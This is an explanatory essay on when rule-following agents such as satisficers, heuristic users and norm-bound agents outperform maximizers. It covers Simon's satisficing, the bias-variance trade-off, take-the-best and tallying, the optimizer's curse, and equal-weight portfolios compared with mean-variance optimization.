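# When do rule-following agents outperform optimizers, and does competition favor maximizers?

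## What is the difference between maximizing, settling for good enough and following a rule?

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The standard agent in economic theory is a maximizer, or optimizer, which picks the action it computes to be best by its objective, with no limit on how far it pushes that objective. Many real agents are rule-following agents, which act on a fixed procedure or constraint and do not recompute the best action each time. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have argued over when rule-following agents do better than maximizers, and whether competition removes everyone who fails to maximize. Both questions now apply to AI agents too, because people have begun to let software buy, sell and set prices for them.

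Rule-followers come in several kinds. A satisficer takes the first option that meets a set standard, called its aspiration level, and stops searching. A heuristic user follows a simple rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. A norm-bound agent pursues a goal but will not take certain actions, such as lying or fixing prices with a rival, even when they would help it reach that goal.

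### Four shopkeepers after a snowstorm

A hardware shop buys snow shovels for $10 each and normally sells them for $15. Suppose that on the day after a blizzard it would sell 40 shovels at $15, 30 at $20 or 18 at $25 (the numbers are invented). Its profit for the day would be $200, $300 or $270.

A maximizer estimates all three figures and charges $20. A satisficer who wants $180 a day checks the usual price first, sees that it will bring in enough, and stops there. A heuristic user adds 50% to the wholesale cost, as on every other day, without considering the snow. The norm-bound shopkeeper does the same calculations as the maximizer and knows that $20 would bring in another $100, but she keeps the price at $15 because she thinks it wrong to profit from her neighbours' emergency.

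Three of the four charge $15, so nobody could tell them apart by price. If the wholesale cost rises to $15 that same morning, the three possible profits fall to $0, $150 and $180.

| Shopkeeper | Price when shovels cost $10 | Price when shovels cost $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | $20 | $25 |
| Satisficer (wants $180 a day) | $15 | $25 |
| Heuristic user (cost plus 50%) | $15 | $22.50 |
| Norm-bound (passes on costs, nothing more) | $15 | $20 |

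The norm in the last row is close to what the public believes. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, asked 107 people by telephone in Toronto and Vancouver about a shop that raised the price of its shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and 82% called the increase unfair. In another question, 79% found it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce. These are opinions about imaginary shops, so they don't show how many real shopkeepers avoid such increases.

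### Simon's satisficer

The idea of the satisficer, who settles for good enough, comes from the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he listed what a maximizer must be able to do: foresee the possible outcomes of every action, put a value on each, rank all the values consistently, and (in the usual version) attach a probability to each outcome. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, when a choice is at all complex.

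Simon replaced the maximizer's scale of value with a much cruder one. For example, a house seller who decides that $15,000 is acceptable counts any offer of at least that much as 1 and any lower offer as 0, then looks for a 1. A maximizer needs the action *a* with the highest value V(*a*), while a satisficer needs any action with V(*a*) ≥ *k*, where *k* is the aspiration level. Satisficing can greatly reduce the search. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he analyzed two test positions using fewer than 100 variations each.

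Simon's first answer to the objection that any seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 was that the seller may never have both offers at once. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. He also let the aspiration level change. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a seller who starts with too high a price eventually lowers it. An agent can also hold several levels at once. Someone comparing jobs can set separate minimums for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how many dollars a sunny day is worth.

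*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of this research, reduces the idea to a short procedure in which an agent sets a level, takes the first alternative that reaches it, and, if none turns up within a fixed period, adjusts the level and keeps searching. The word dates from 1956, when Simon published a follow-up article about an organism with very limited mental abilities that survives this way.

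Economists often treat satisficing as maximizing that includes the cost of search. A used-car buyer, in this view, stops looking when one more visit to a dealer would cost more than it is worth. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) reject this view in *Bounding rationality to the world*. I think the objection is rightly framed in terms of what the buyer must know, because to stop at exactly that point, she has to foresee what the next visit would turn up.

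That takes more knowledge than plain maximizing, whereas Simon's satisficer needs only a minimum acceptable level and a way to tell whether an offer meets it.

### Computing the best action, or just ending up there

In an appendix, Simon worked out what a maximizing house-seller would do. Each day, she should refuse any offer below what she can expect to get by waiting, which she can calculate by working backwards from the last day. Say she has three days, with one offer a day that is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day she must take whatever she is offered, which is $15,000 on average. On day two she therefore holds out for more than $15,000, and that policy is worth (1/3 × 18,000) + (2/3 × 15,000) = $16,000. So on day one she turns down anything under $16,000.

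To an observer, the maximizing seller looks exactly like a satisficer whose aspiration level drifts downwards, but maximizing requires her to know the odds of every future offer. Simon thought most sellers don't know these odds and instead start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust.

An agent that computes no optimum can still reach one, so it can also be mistaken for a maximizer. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, list a rule for catching a flying ball. A fielder who keeps her eyes on the ball and moves so that the viewing angle stays constant arrives at the right spot as if she had solved the equations of its flight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, saying that someone behaves as if she were maximizing implies that she isn't. Many economists, following Milton Friedman, accept "as if" descriptions because they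 want to predict choices and don't much care how people reach them. Some add that market competition leaves only firms that behave this way. The mark-up shopkeeper shows the limit of that approach. In a week when 50% happens to be the most profitable margin, she sets the same prices as a maximizer, but only until demand shifts.

### Shortcuts and norms

The heuristic user and the norm-bound shopkeeper both follow a rule, but the heuristic is a shortcut that replaces a calculation, while the norm rules out some actions. The success of one therefore doesn't show that the other will succeed.

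The true profit from charging price *a* is V(*a*), which no shopkeeper knows. The maximizer estimates it with G(*a*) and charges the price at which G is highest. If G is badly off, that price can earn less than a crude mark-up would have, so a shortcut can beat calculation even when the goal is profit.

A norm shrinks the set of permitted prices from A to some smaller set P. The best option in P can equal the best option in A but never exceed it:

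max V(*a*) over P ≤ max V(*a*) over A.

For the shopkeeper in the storm, the gap is $100. If a rival across the road charges $20, that gap is her compliance cost, the profit an agent gives up by keeping a norm that a rival breaks. Evidence that mark-up pricing works well would not reduce this cost.

Norms can still benefit an agent in other ways. One is that V already includes how customers respond later. Kahneman and colleagues cite economists who explain fair pricing as serving long-run profit, because customers who feel cheated start looking for another shop. But a shopkeeper who holds the price at $15 for that reason is a maximizer who looks further ahead. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish this from what they call a more radical assumption, that some firms stay fair even where nobody can punish them. Only those firms are norm-bound in the sense used here. A norm can also protect an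 agent from its own bad guesses, as when a trader overestimates the gains from cheating. Determining how often these benefits cover the compliance cost requires evidence about norms, rivals and punishment.

### What the agent can know

How badly the maximizer's guess goes wrong depends on the environment. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. An agent faces risk when it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette, and uncertainty when it does not.

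In 1954, Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory (the theory of choosing by probabilities that one updates as evidence arrives), similarly limited his theory to a "small world", in which the agent can list every future state and every consequence of its actions. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer, 2019) emphasizes the two activities Savage placed outside the small world. One was planning a picnic, where something unforeseen can always happen. The other was playing chess, where the rules are clear but there are too many possible games, around 10¹²⁰, for anyone to check. Computer scientists call problems like chess intractable.

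Whether a simple rule can beat more calculation depends on why the problem is hard. If the problem is just very large, more calculation usually helps, even if it never reaches the optimum. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without having solved the game, partly by examining vastly more positions. But when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, extra calculation may only add precision to a wrong model.

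In a non-stationary environment, regularities change, so old data mislead. Ten winters of sales records are less useful to the shopkeeper once a discount store has opened down the road. She still faces only risk if she knows the odds of each change in advance, but usually she doesn't. As an example, Neth and Gigerenzer say that large banks' value-at-risk models, which estimate likely losses from probabilities, missed every financial crisis.

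Artinger and colleagues conclude from their survey that satisficing is typically inferior under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty. Under uncertainty, neither calculation nor any other method is guaranteed to give the best result.

### Rational by what standard?

Ecological rationality is the view that a decision rule is good or bad only relative to an environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two birds. Where plants teem with insects and few insects are in flight, a bird that picks them off leaves does well, but one that catches its prey in the air would go hungry. Simon compared the mind and its surroundings to the two blades of a pair of scissors, and Todd and Gigerenzer use the comparison to argue that studying only the mind or only its surroundings cannot explain how decisions are made.

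The rival view holds that rationality means consistency. In its best-known form, an agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. If it prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with the same third gamble must not reverse that preference. A theorem from the 1940s by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent who meets these conditions, plus a technical one called continuity, chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability. The agent doesn't have to actually calculate this. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Inquiry under bounds* that such a standard is the same for toddlers, thirty-somethings and toads, regardless of their cognitive abilities.

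Defenders of consistency reply that inconsistency costs money. They argue that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and so will keep trading in a circle and losing money. This is called a money pump. Gigerenzer describes a literature review he co-wrote that looked for people who had been exploited this way. It found none in more than 100 studies of circular preferences. Of more than 1,000 articles on preference reversals, where people rank two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks, only four tested for any cost.

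Four in a thousand is weak evidence, and Gigerenzer warns against treating missing evidence of costs as evidence that there are none. The review also found that reversals largely disappeared once people faced financial feedback or traders who exploited them. Inconsistency may therefore be harmless in ordinary life because people drop it when it starts to harm them, which is roughly what a defender of the axioms would expect in a competitive market.

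If ecological rationality counts a rule as rational wherever it works, the label explains nothing until someone specifies beforehand which environments suit the rule. Artinger and colleagues accept this requirement. They want researchers to compare strategies on cases that were not used to fit them, and to score them by a measure such as profit or accuracy.

### Doing well and lasting

Such contests answer one question: which agent performs better in a given environment? Which agents remain after competition is a different question. Simon touched on it in a footnote to the 1955 paper, where he allowed that one might judge an organism by the "survival value of its choice mechanism". Two shops are enough to show that the answers can differ:

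- The bold shop stakes everything each year, and either multiplies its capital by 2.5 or goes bust, with even odds.
- The careful shop has a rule against staking everything, and grows by 5% a year.

A shopkeeper who maximizes expected money runs the bold shop, which gains 25% a year on average. Over ten years, its expected capital grows to about 9.3 times the starting amount, compared with 1.6 times for the careful shop, but the bold shop has only a one in 1,024 chance of still being open. A high average return is therefore poor evidence that a shop will survive ten years. The example does not prove that maximizers die out, because a maximizer who put enough value on staying in business would have chosen the careful shop.

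## How can a rule that ignores information predict better than a model that uses it all?

Statistics explains exactly when a shortcut such as the 50% mark-up beats a calculation. This explanation doesn't cover norms, because their purpose isn't to improve a forecast.

Say the owner of the hardware shop forecasts tomorrow's sales from last winter's records. A different winter would have given her different records, and so a different forecast. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of all the forecasts she could have ended up with. Variance measures how far those forecasts scatter around their own average. Noise is whatever no forecast could have caught, like a customer whose shovel happens to snap that morning. Together they make up the error:

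expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

A method that uses all the information can fit almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low. But it has to estimate more numbers from the same records, and each estimate partly reflects chance variation in those records, which raises the method's variance. A crude rule predicts better whenever it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias.

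### Guessing zero

The simplest case has one unknown number. Suppose that on rainy days the shop sells 2 more items than usual on average (μ = 2), and that individual days scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 10 (σ = 10). One owner ignores the weather and puts the effect of rain at zero. She is wrong by 2 however many records she keeps, so her squared error is μ² = 4, all of it bias. Another owner averages the figures from *n* rainy days. Her estimate has no bias, but its variance is σ²/n, or 100/n. Ignoring the rain is therefore better as long as

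μ² < σ²/n, which means n < σ²/μ² = 100/4 = 25.

With 10 rainy days on record, the owner who ignores them has an error of 4, and the owner who uses them has an error of 10. At 25 days their errors are equal. At 100 days the second owner's error is down to 1, and it stays lower than the first owner's from then on.

The advantage is smaller than it looks, since a forecast for any single day also faces noise of 100. At 10 days, the total is 104 for guessing zero and 110 for the estimate. Guessing zero does well only because the true effect is close to zero. If rain brought in 20 extra sales, guessing zero would have a squared error of 400, and an estimate from a single rainy day would be more accurate. Waters and Honenberger (2024) argue in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that in AI systems, too, a bias improves accuracy only if its direction and size suit the case.

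The same thing happens with curves. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in the year 2000. More flexible curves fitted the 30 days better, but as flexibility increased, the error on other days first fell and then rose. Statisticians call this rise overfitting. The best predictor was a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4. Separating bias from variance requires knowing the true curve, so they also invented a town whose temperature follows a polynomial of degree 3. A degree-2 polynomial predicted that town's temperature better than a degree-10 polynomial did, even though only the degree-10 polynomial can match the true curve.

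### Take-the-best and tallying

Much of the research on simple rules concerns comparisons, such as which of two cities has more homeless people per head. A cue is any fact that might help with the answer. A cue's validity is the share of its answers that are correct when it is used alone, counting only pairs in which the two options differ on that cue: v = R/(R + W), where R is the number of right answers and W is the number of wrong ones.

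Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein published in 1996, works like this:

1. Rank the cues by validity.
2. Look up the top cue for both options. If it is the same for both, go to the next cue.
3. At the first cue that differs, stop and choose the option it favours. If no cue differs, guess.

Tallying is even cruder in one respect, because it ignores how much each cue matters. It counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with more, so an agent only has to know which way each cue points.

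*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives an example about homelessness in American cities in the 1980s. The cues are listed from most to least valid, and a 1 means that the cue points to more homelessness.

| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
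| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Homeless per million* | *10,526* | *6,618* | *5,024* | *2,671* |

Take Chicago and New Orleans. Neither has rent control, so take-the-best moves on to vacant homes, finds a difference, and picks Chicago without looking at the other four cues. Tallying gives Chicago 4 and New Orleans 3, so it also picks Chicago. Both are right. For Chicago against New York, both rules pick New York, and both are wrong. (A cue doesn't have to be a cause. Cities with rent control had more homelessness in these data, whatever the reason.)

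Simple rules are usually compared with multiple regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of all the cues. The weights are the ones that best fit past records, taking into account the overlap between cues.

### Equal weights

Psychologists noticed in the 1970s that those carefully chosen weights often improved predictions very little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared regression with a formula that puts all the predictors on a common scale and weights them equally. The last two columns show how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

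| What they predicted | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois graduate students' grades | 90 | 10 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon graduate students' later ratings by faculty | 111 | 3 | .48 | .38 |
| Psychiatric patients' diagnosis (neurosis or psychosis) | 861 | 11 | .34 | .46 |

Regression won clearly in the last row, where there were 78 patients per predictor. That fits Dawes's rule of thumb that regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before its weights beat equal ones. The Illinois study fell short of that, with nine observations per predictor.

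Weights matter so little because the weighted sum changes slowly as they change. If two cues X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y give opposite cues double weight, but their results still correlate at .80. Dawes calls this a flat maximum. Even weights drawn at random, with only their signs fixed in advance, produced predictions with an average correlation of .39 with the Oregon ratings, slightly higher than regression's.

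Someone still has to choose the predictors and decide whether each should be added or subtracted. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining the predictors afterwards. One of his examples predicts marital happiness as the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting, and people didn't need data to know which to subtract. Among 27 people at Oregon, the difference correlated .40 with self-reported happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor alone.

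### Twenty data sets

Gigerenzer and Brighton acknowledge that these early tests were slightly biased towards equal weights, because researchers checked only regression on new cases. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected that in 1999 with 20 data sets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. The tasks included comparing drop-out rates in Chicago high schools, house prices, professors' salaries and rainfall. Each data set had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers drew half the objects at random, trained every method on pairs from that half, and tested it on pairs from the other half.

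Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages. Minimalist is take-the-best with the cues in random order.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on old cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the old cases best but lost nine points on the new ones, while each of the simple rules lost four. Decision theorists who heard about the study beforehand had guessed that take-the-best would score 5 to 10 points below regression.

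Still, the lead is only three correct answers in a hundred. The researchers had also split nearly all the cues at the median, so that a city's unemployment, for example, was recorded only as high or low. This discarded detail that regression might have used, and the lead could have been smaller with the original figures.

Take-the-best has also been tested against stronger methods than multiple regression. In 2003, Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network, a decision-tree program and methods that look for the most similar past case. The task was to tell which of two German cities is larger. Take-the-best kept up until the methods had learned from more than 40% of the cities, and then fell behind. But the test included the training cities, which rewards memorizing them. When Brighton repeated the comparison in 2006 with separate test cities, take-the-best led at every sample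 size, and he found much the same pattern across the 20 data sets.

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe one rival that did better than take-the-best, a Bayesian network, which estimates which cues depend on which others. Take-the-best came within three percentage points of it on average, and the network needed days of computing in 1999. Take-the-best therefore beat plain regression by about as much as it may have trailed this more careful model.

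Gigerenzer and Brighton describe retail managers who assume a customer is inactive after nine months without a purchase. In a 2008 test, this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated model of purchase histories. Splitting savings equally among funds has also done well compared with optimized portfolios, for related reasons.

### When a crude rule loses little

The exact weights don't matter when one option dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Any method that has the signs right will choose the dominant option. This is true of four of the six pairs in the table of cities, since Los Angeles dominates the other three cities and New York dominates New Orleans. The more often one option dominates, the less an agent gains from knowing the exact weights.

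Take-the-best also loses no accuracy by ignoring later cues when the weights fall off so steeply that each is larger than all the later ones put together, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Once a cue favours one option, the later cues can't reverse the choice, even if they all favour the other option. Gigerenzer and colleagues found this pattern in 4 of the 20 data sets, so it can't explain most of the rule's success.

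Simple rules can also do well when cues are redundant. If unemployment and poverty nearly always go together, regression has trouble separating their effects, and its weights vary widely from one sample to the next. Take-the-best avoids this problem by using only one of the two cues, which usually loses little information. Tallying also avoids unstable weights, but it counts nearly the same fact twice. In *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011) recommend take-the-best when cues overlap and differ considerably in validity, and tallying when they overlap little and are about equally valid.

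Both rules tend to predict better than regression when samples are small and noisy, because most of the error then comes from variance. According to early work by Einhorn and Hogarth, cited by Gigerenzer and Brighton, equal weights do well when there are no more than ten objects per cue and even the best formula explains at most half the variation in the outcome.

Take-the-best can be outperformed even in an environment that seems to suit it. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with steeply falling weights and uncorrelated cues, in which take-the-best has zero bias. It still predicted less accurately than a variant that orders the cues by recalculating each one's validity given the cues already looked up. The result about steep weights assumes that the agent knows the right order. An agent that has to estimate the order from a sample can get it wrong, and in this case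 the variant's estimates varied less from sample to sample. In a second artificial environment, take-the-best predicted better than the variant. The difference in accuracy came from variance in both environments, which makes it hard to tell from an environment's structure alone which rule will predict better.

### Does "less is more" just mean "regularize"?

To regularize is to hold a flexible model back, so that it responds less to the accidents of its sample. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), argue that this is all the simple rules achieve, and that they overdo it. They begin with ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimize

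squared error on the records + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

With θ at zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ means a stronger prior, which is the agent's belief, before seeing the data, that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues fixed the sign of each weight and then strengthened the prior without limit. All the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach 1. A comparison depends only on these ratios, so the result is tallying. A second model, whose prior suppresses only the information about how cues overlap, becomes take-the-best when the agent follows the single strongest signal.

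Regression and the simple rules are therefore two ends of one scale. Parpart and colleagues tested the points in between on the same 20 data sets, with the direction of each cue given, training on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. A prior of intermediate strength did best in every data set at every sample size. Regression even beat tallying, because it could no longer get the direction of a cue wrong. Some of tallying's earlier lead must therefore have come from regression getting directions wrong.

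The rainy days show why the middle is better. An owner doesn't have to choose between zero and her average. She can multiply the average by some factor *c* between 0 and 1, which gives an error of

c²σ²/n + (1 − c)²μ².

With 10 rainy days, the best factor is 2/7, or about 0.29, which gives an error of about 2.9, compared with 4 for guessing zero and 10 for the plain average. She can't calculate the best factor without knowing μ, which is what she wants to learn. But she doesn't need the exact value, since any factor between 0 and 0.57 beats guessing zero.

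Defenders of simple rules can reply that Parpart and colleagues chose the best strength by its accuracy on the test comparisons, whereas an agent with ten records has to choose one beforehand and may choose badly. Parpart and colleagues also divided pairs of objects at random, rather than dividing the objects themselves as Czerlinski and colleagues had, so the same house could appear in both training and test. That probably helped the flexible models.

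Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, object that Parpart and colleagues studied only basic heuristics on simplistic problems, and assumed too much knowledge of the possible states and outcomes. If the problems are too simple, that also weakens the case for take-the-best, whose reputation rests on the same data sets. Fu and Sridharan's own evidence is a simulated household assistant that outperformed language-model baselines. It uses simple heuristics to work out which object a person means by "a fruit", but it also draws on logical rules and each user's habits, so its success can't be credited to the heuristics alone.

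For prediction from a fixed set of cues, Parpart and colleagues have the stronger argument. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves list ridge regression as a relative of the simple rules, and both sides attribute the effect to variance. They disagree about whether discarding information is ever the best policy, and the 20 data sets suggest that giving it less weight is usually better. The simple rules still have the advantage of needing no tuning, and tallying can be used before there are any data. The proof that more information never hurts also applies only to an agent whose model is correctly specified, so it doesn't cover an agent that cannot list the possible outcomes.

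### An agent unsure of its own evidence

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, tries to show that even a Bayesian should sometimes stop consulting cues early if she doesn't know how far to trust them. The agent in his model chooses how many cues to use by minimizing expected free energy, a quantity from a theory of the brain called active inference. Each further cue lowers this quantity by telling the agent something about the world, but also raises it by moving the agent's beliefs about its own reliability away from where they started. Once the second effect outweighs the first, the agent should stop. The second effect would remain even if computing took no time or effort.

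It is debatable whether that movement should count against the agent. In Bogdan's simplest model, the expected movement equals the information that a cue carries about how good the agent's starting belief was. An ordinary Bayesian would call that learning and expect it to be harmless at worst. Bogdan accepts that uncertainty about one's prior does not produce early stopping by itself. Early stopping also depends on scoring the agent by free energy rather than by, say, profit or correct answers.

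Stopping after exactly one cue was also rarely optimal in that model. It was strictly best in 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings, mostly where the first cue was right about 99% of the time and the others were barely better than chance. Almost any method would rely mainly on the first cue under those conditions. In a second model, which uses continuous quantities, Bogdan derives a wider range of conditions that favor early stopping.

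He then tested the idea on seven language models by varying how long they reasoned before answering. Some questions had definite answers, while others were open-ended, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas like which of two patients should get the only ventilator. Longer reasoning cut accuracy on the open-ended questions by 17.3 percentage points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5) but caused no such drop on the questions with definite answers. The drop was clear in the capable mid-to-large models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

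This is evidence that more deliberation can make answers worse, but it bears only loosely on take-the-best, because a model that writes more reasoning steps isn't looking up more facts. "Accuracy" on an ethical dilemma also depends on someone's scoring scheme, whereas the population of a German city is a matter of fact.

### What large data sets change

More data reduce variance but not the bias of a fixed rule. With 2,500 rainy days on record, the average has an error of 0.04, while guessing zero still has an error of 4. Parpart and colleagues found the same reversal in house prices, where take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons and lost to it after 100. Take-the-best led throughout for the German cities, but this is a weaker exception than it seems, because there were only 83 cities and even the largest training sample was small.

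Modern learning methods have narrowed the advantage of simple rules further. They control variance with penalties and priors, so their designers rarely have to discard cues. Very large neural networks also depart from the textbook curve, on which error rises once a model becomes too flexible. Beyond a certain size, adding parameters often lowers the error again.

The crude rules are therefore strongest when there are few relevant records. A retailer with ten million past sales may have no relevant records for a product that nobody has sold before.

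## Why does the option that looks best so often disappoint?

A set of forecasts can be right on average and still mislead the person who acts on them. Suppose the owner of the hardware shop is choosing one new product line from three candidates. Each would earn $1,000 a season, but she doesn't know that. Her estimates are unbiased, and their errors have a standard deviation of $200. If she stocks the line with the highest estimate, she will expect about $1,170 on average and get $1,000.

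An option is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated, so someone who picks the highest-ranked option tends to pick an overestimated one. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. A similar effect in auctions is called the winner's curse. For example, the builder who bids lowest for a contract has probably underestimated the cost.

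When the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average disappointment depends only on the number of options and the size of the errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's figures, and the last column converts them into the shop owner's dollars.

| Options compared | Average disappointment, in standard deviations | For the shop owner |
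|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | $112 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $170 |
| 4 | 1.03 | $206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $308 |

The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. Let *i* be the option she picks and *j* the one that is truly best, and write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. She picked *i*, so V*ᵢ* is at least as high as V*ⱼ*. And μ*ᵢ* is at most μ*ⱼ*, because *j* is the best. Therefore

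V*ᵢ* − μ*ᵢ* ≥ V*ⱼ* − μ*ⱼ*.

The right-hand side averages zero, since her estimate of *j* is unbiased, so the left-hand side, her disappointment, averages zero or more.

The curse weakens when the options differ a lot, because the best one then usually has the highest estimate too. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the owner picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these results. A simulation error in the original paper had put the disappointment at only 0.22 and 0.05. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the owner overestimates how many people will visit the shop, all three estimates rise together, so the mistake doesn't affect which line she picks.

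### When the highest estimate is the wrong choice

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic, but the decision itself may be fine. If the three estimates are equally noisy and the owner has no other information, she should still stock the line with the highest one, but she shouldn't budget for $1,170.

The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be off by as much as 19 coins either way, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who goes by the labels alone takes the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

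Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with the agent's prior for options of that kind. Suppose true values are normally distributed around an average *m* with variance τ², and an estimate V has an error variance of σ². The best guess at the true value is then

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

This correction moves noisier estimates closer to the average. Say the owner's past product lines earned $1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. She has a rough estimate of $1,300 for garden tools (σ = 200) and a trial-based estimate of $1,100 for paint (σ = 50). The fraction in brackets is 0.2 for the tools and 0.8 for the paint, so the corrected values are $1,060 and $1,080. She should stock the paint. If her prior and her error variances are right, her disappointment will average zero, even though she still picks the highest corrected value.

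To use the Bayesian remedy, the owner needs to know the average and spread of the true values, the reliability of each estimate, and any tendency for the errors to move together. Ben-Haim objects that the remedy doesn't say where the agent is to get these distributions. The choice of prior can also determine which product she stocks. If she wrongly believes that product lines earn $1,200 on average, the same formula gives $1,220 for the tools and $1,120 for the paint. She then stocks the tools, expecting them to earn $160 more than they will on average.

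Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value *q*, much like Simon's aspiration level, and picks the option with the largest margin for error, (V − q)/s, where *V* is the option's estimated value and *s* is the typical size of the error in that estimate. If the owner needs $900, the margin is 2 for the tools and 4 for the paint, so she picks the paint. If she needs $1,200, only the tools have any margin. Her estimates are still just as over-optimistic, and she still needs to know how reliable each one is.

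### Markowitz's formula

Investors face this problem with real money. The simplest way to divide savings among N assets is to put 1/N in each, and a rabbi in about the fourth century already recommended thirds, in land, merchandise and cash. The modern alternative is mean-variance optimization, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It chooses the holdings *x* that maximize

x′μ − (γ/2) x′Σx.

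Here μ lists each asset's expected return above a safe interest rate. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each return varies and how the returns move together, and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The first term is the expected gain and the second is a penalty for risk. The solution is

x = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ,

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by it is the matrix version of dividing by risk, and dividing by a very small number magnifies any error in what is being divided.

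*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example of how badly a small estimation error can distort a portfolio. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility (standard deviation) of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The right portfolio puts half the money in each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of her money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means she borrows the second asset and sells it to buy more of the first.

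The arithmetic explains why. If the investor holds both assets, their risks add up. If she buys one and sells the other, they nearly cancel. The formula therefore treats the two parts of the estimated returns very differently:

- It divides the part that the assets share, 8.5%, by 0.0796, which gives a holding of about 1.07 in each.
- It divides the part that separates them, half a point up for one and half a point down for the other, by 0.0004. That gives +12.5 and −12.5.

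The totals are 13.57 and −11.43, which the investor scales to 635% and −535% so that they add up to 100%. The formula treats an error of one percentage point as a nearly riskless profit.

*The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) cites Richard Michaud's 1989 description of mean-variance optimization as an "error-maximiser". It also reports a central finding of later research, that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances. Expected returns are notoriously hard to estimate.

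### Fourteen models against an equal split

The best-known test is *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), which compared the 1/N rule with 14 optimizing models on seven sets of monthly returns. Each month, a model estimated its inputs from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio, and was credited with that portfolio's return the following month. The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

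None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N. The 2006 draft gives the monthly Sharpe ratios for plain mean-variance optimization, including three of the data sets:

| Assets | Optimized with hindsight | Optimized in advance | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock market sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
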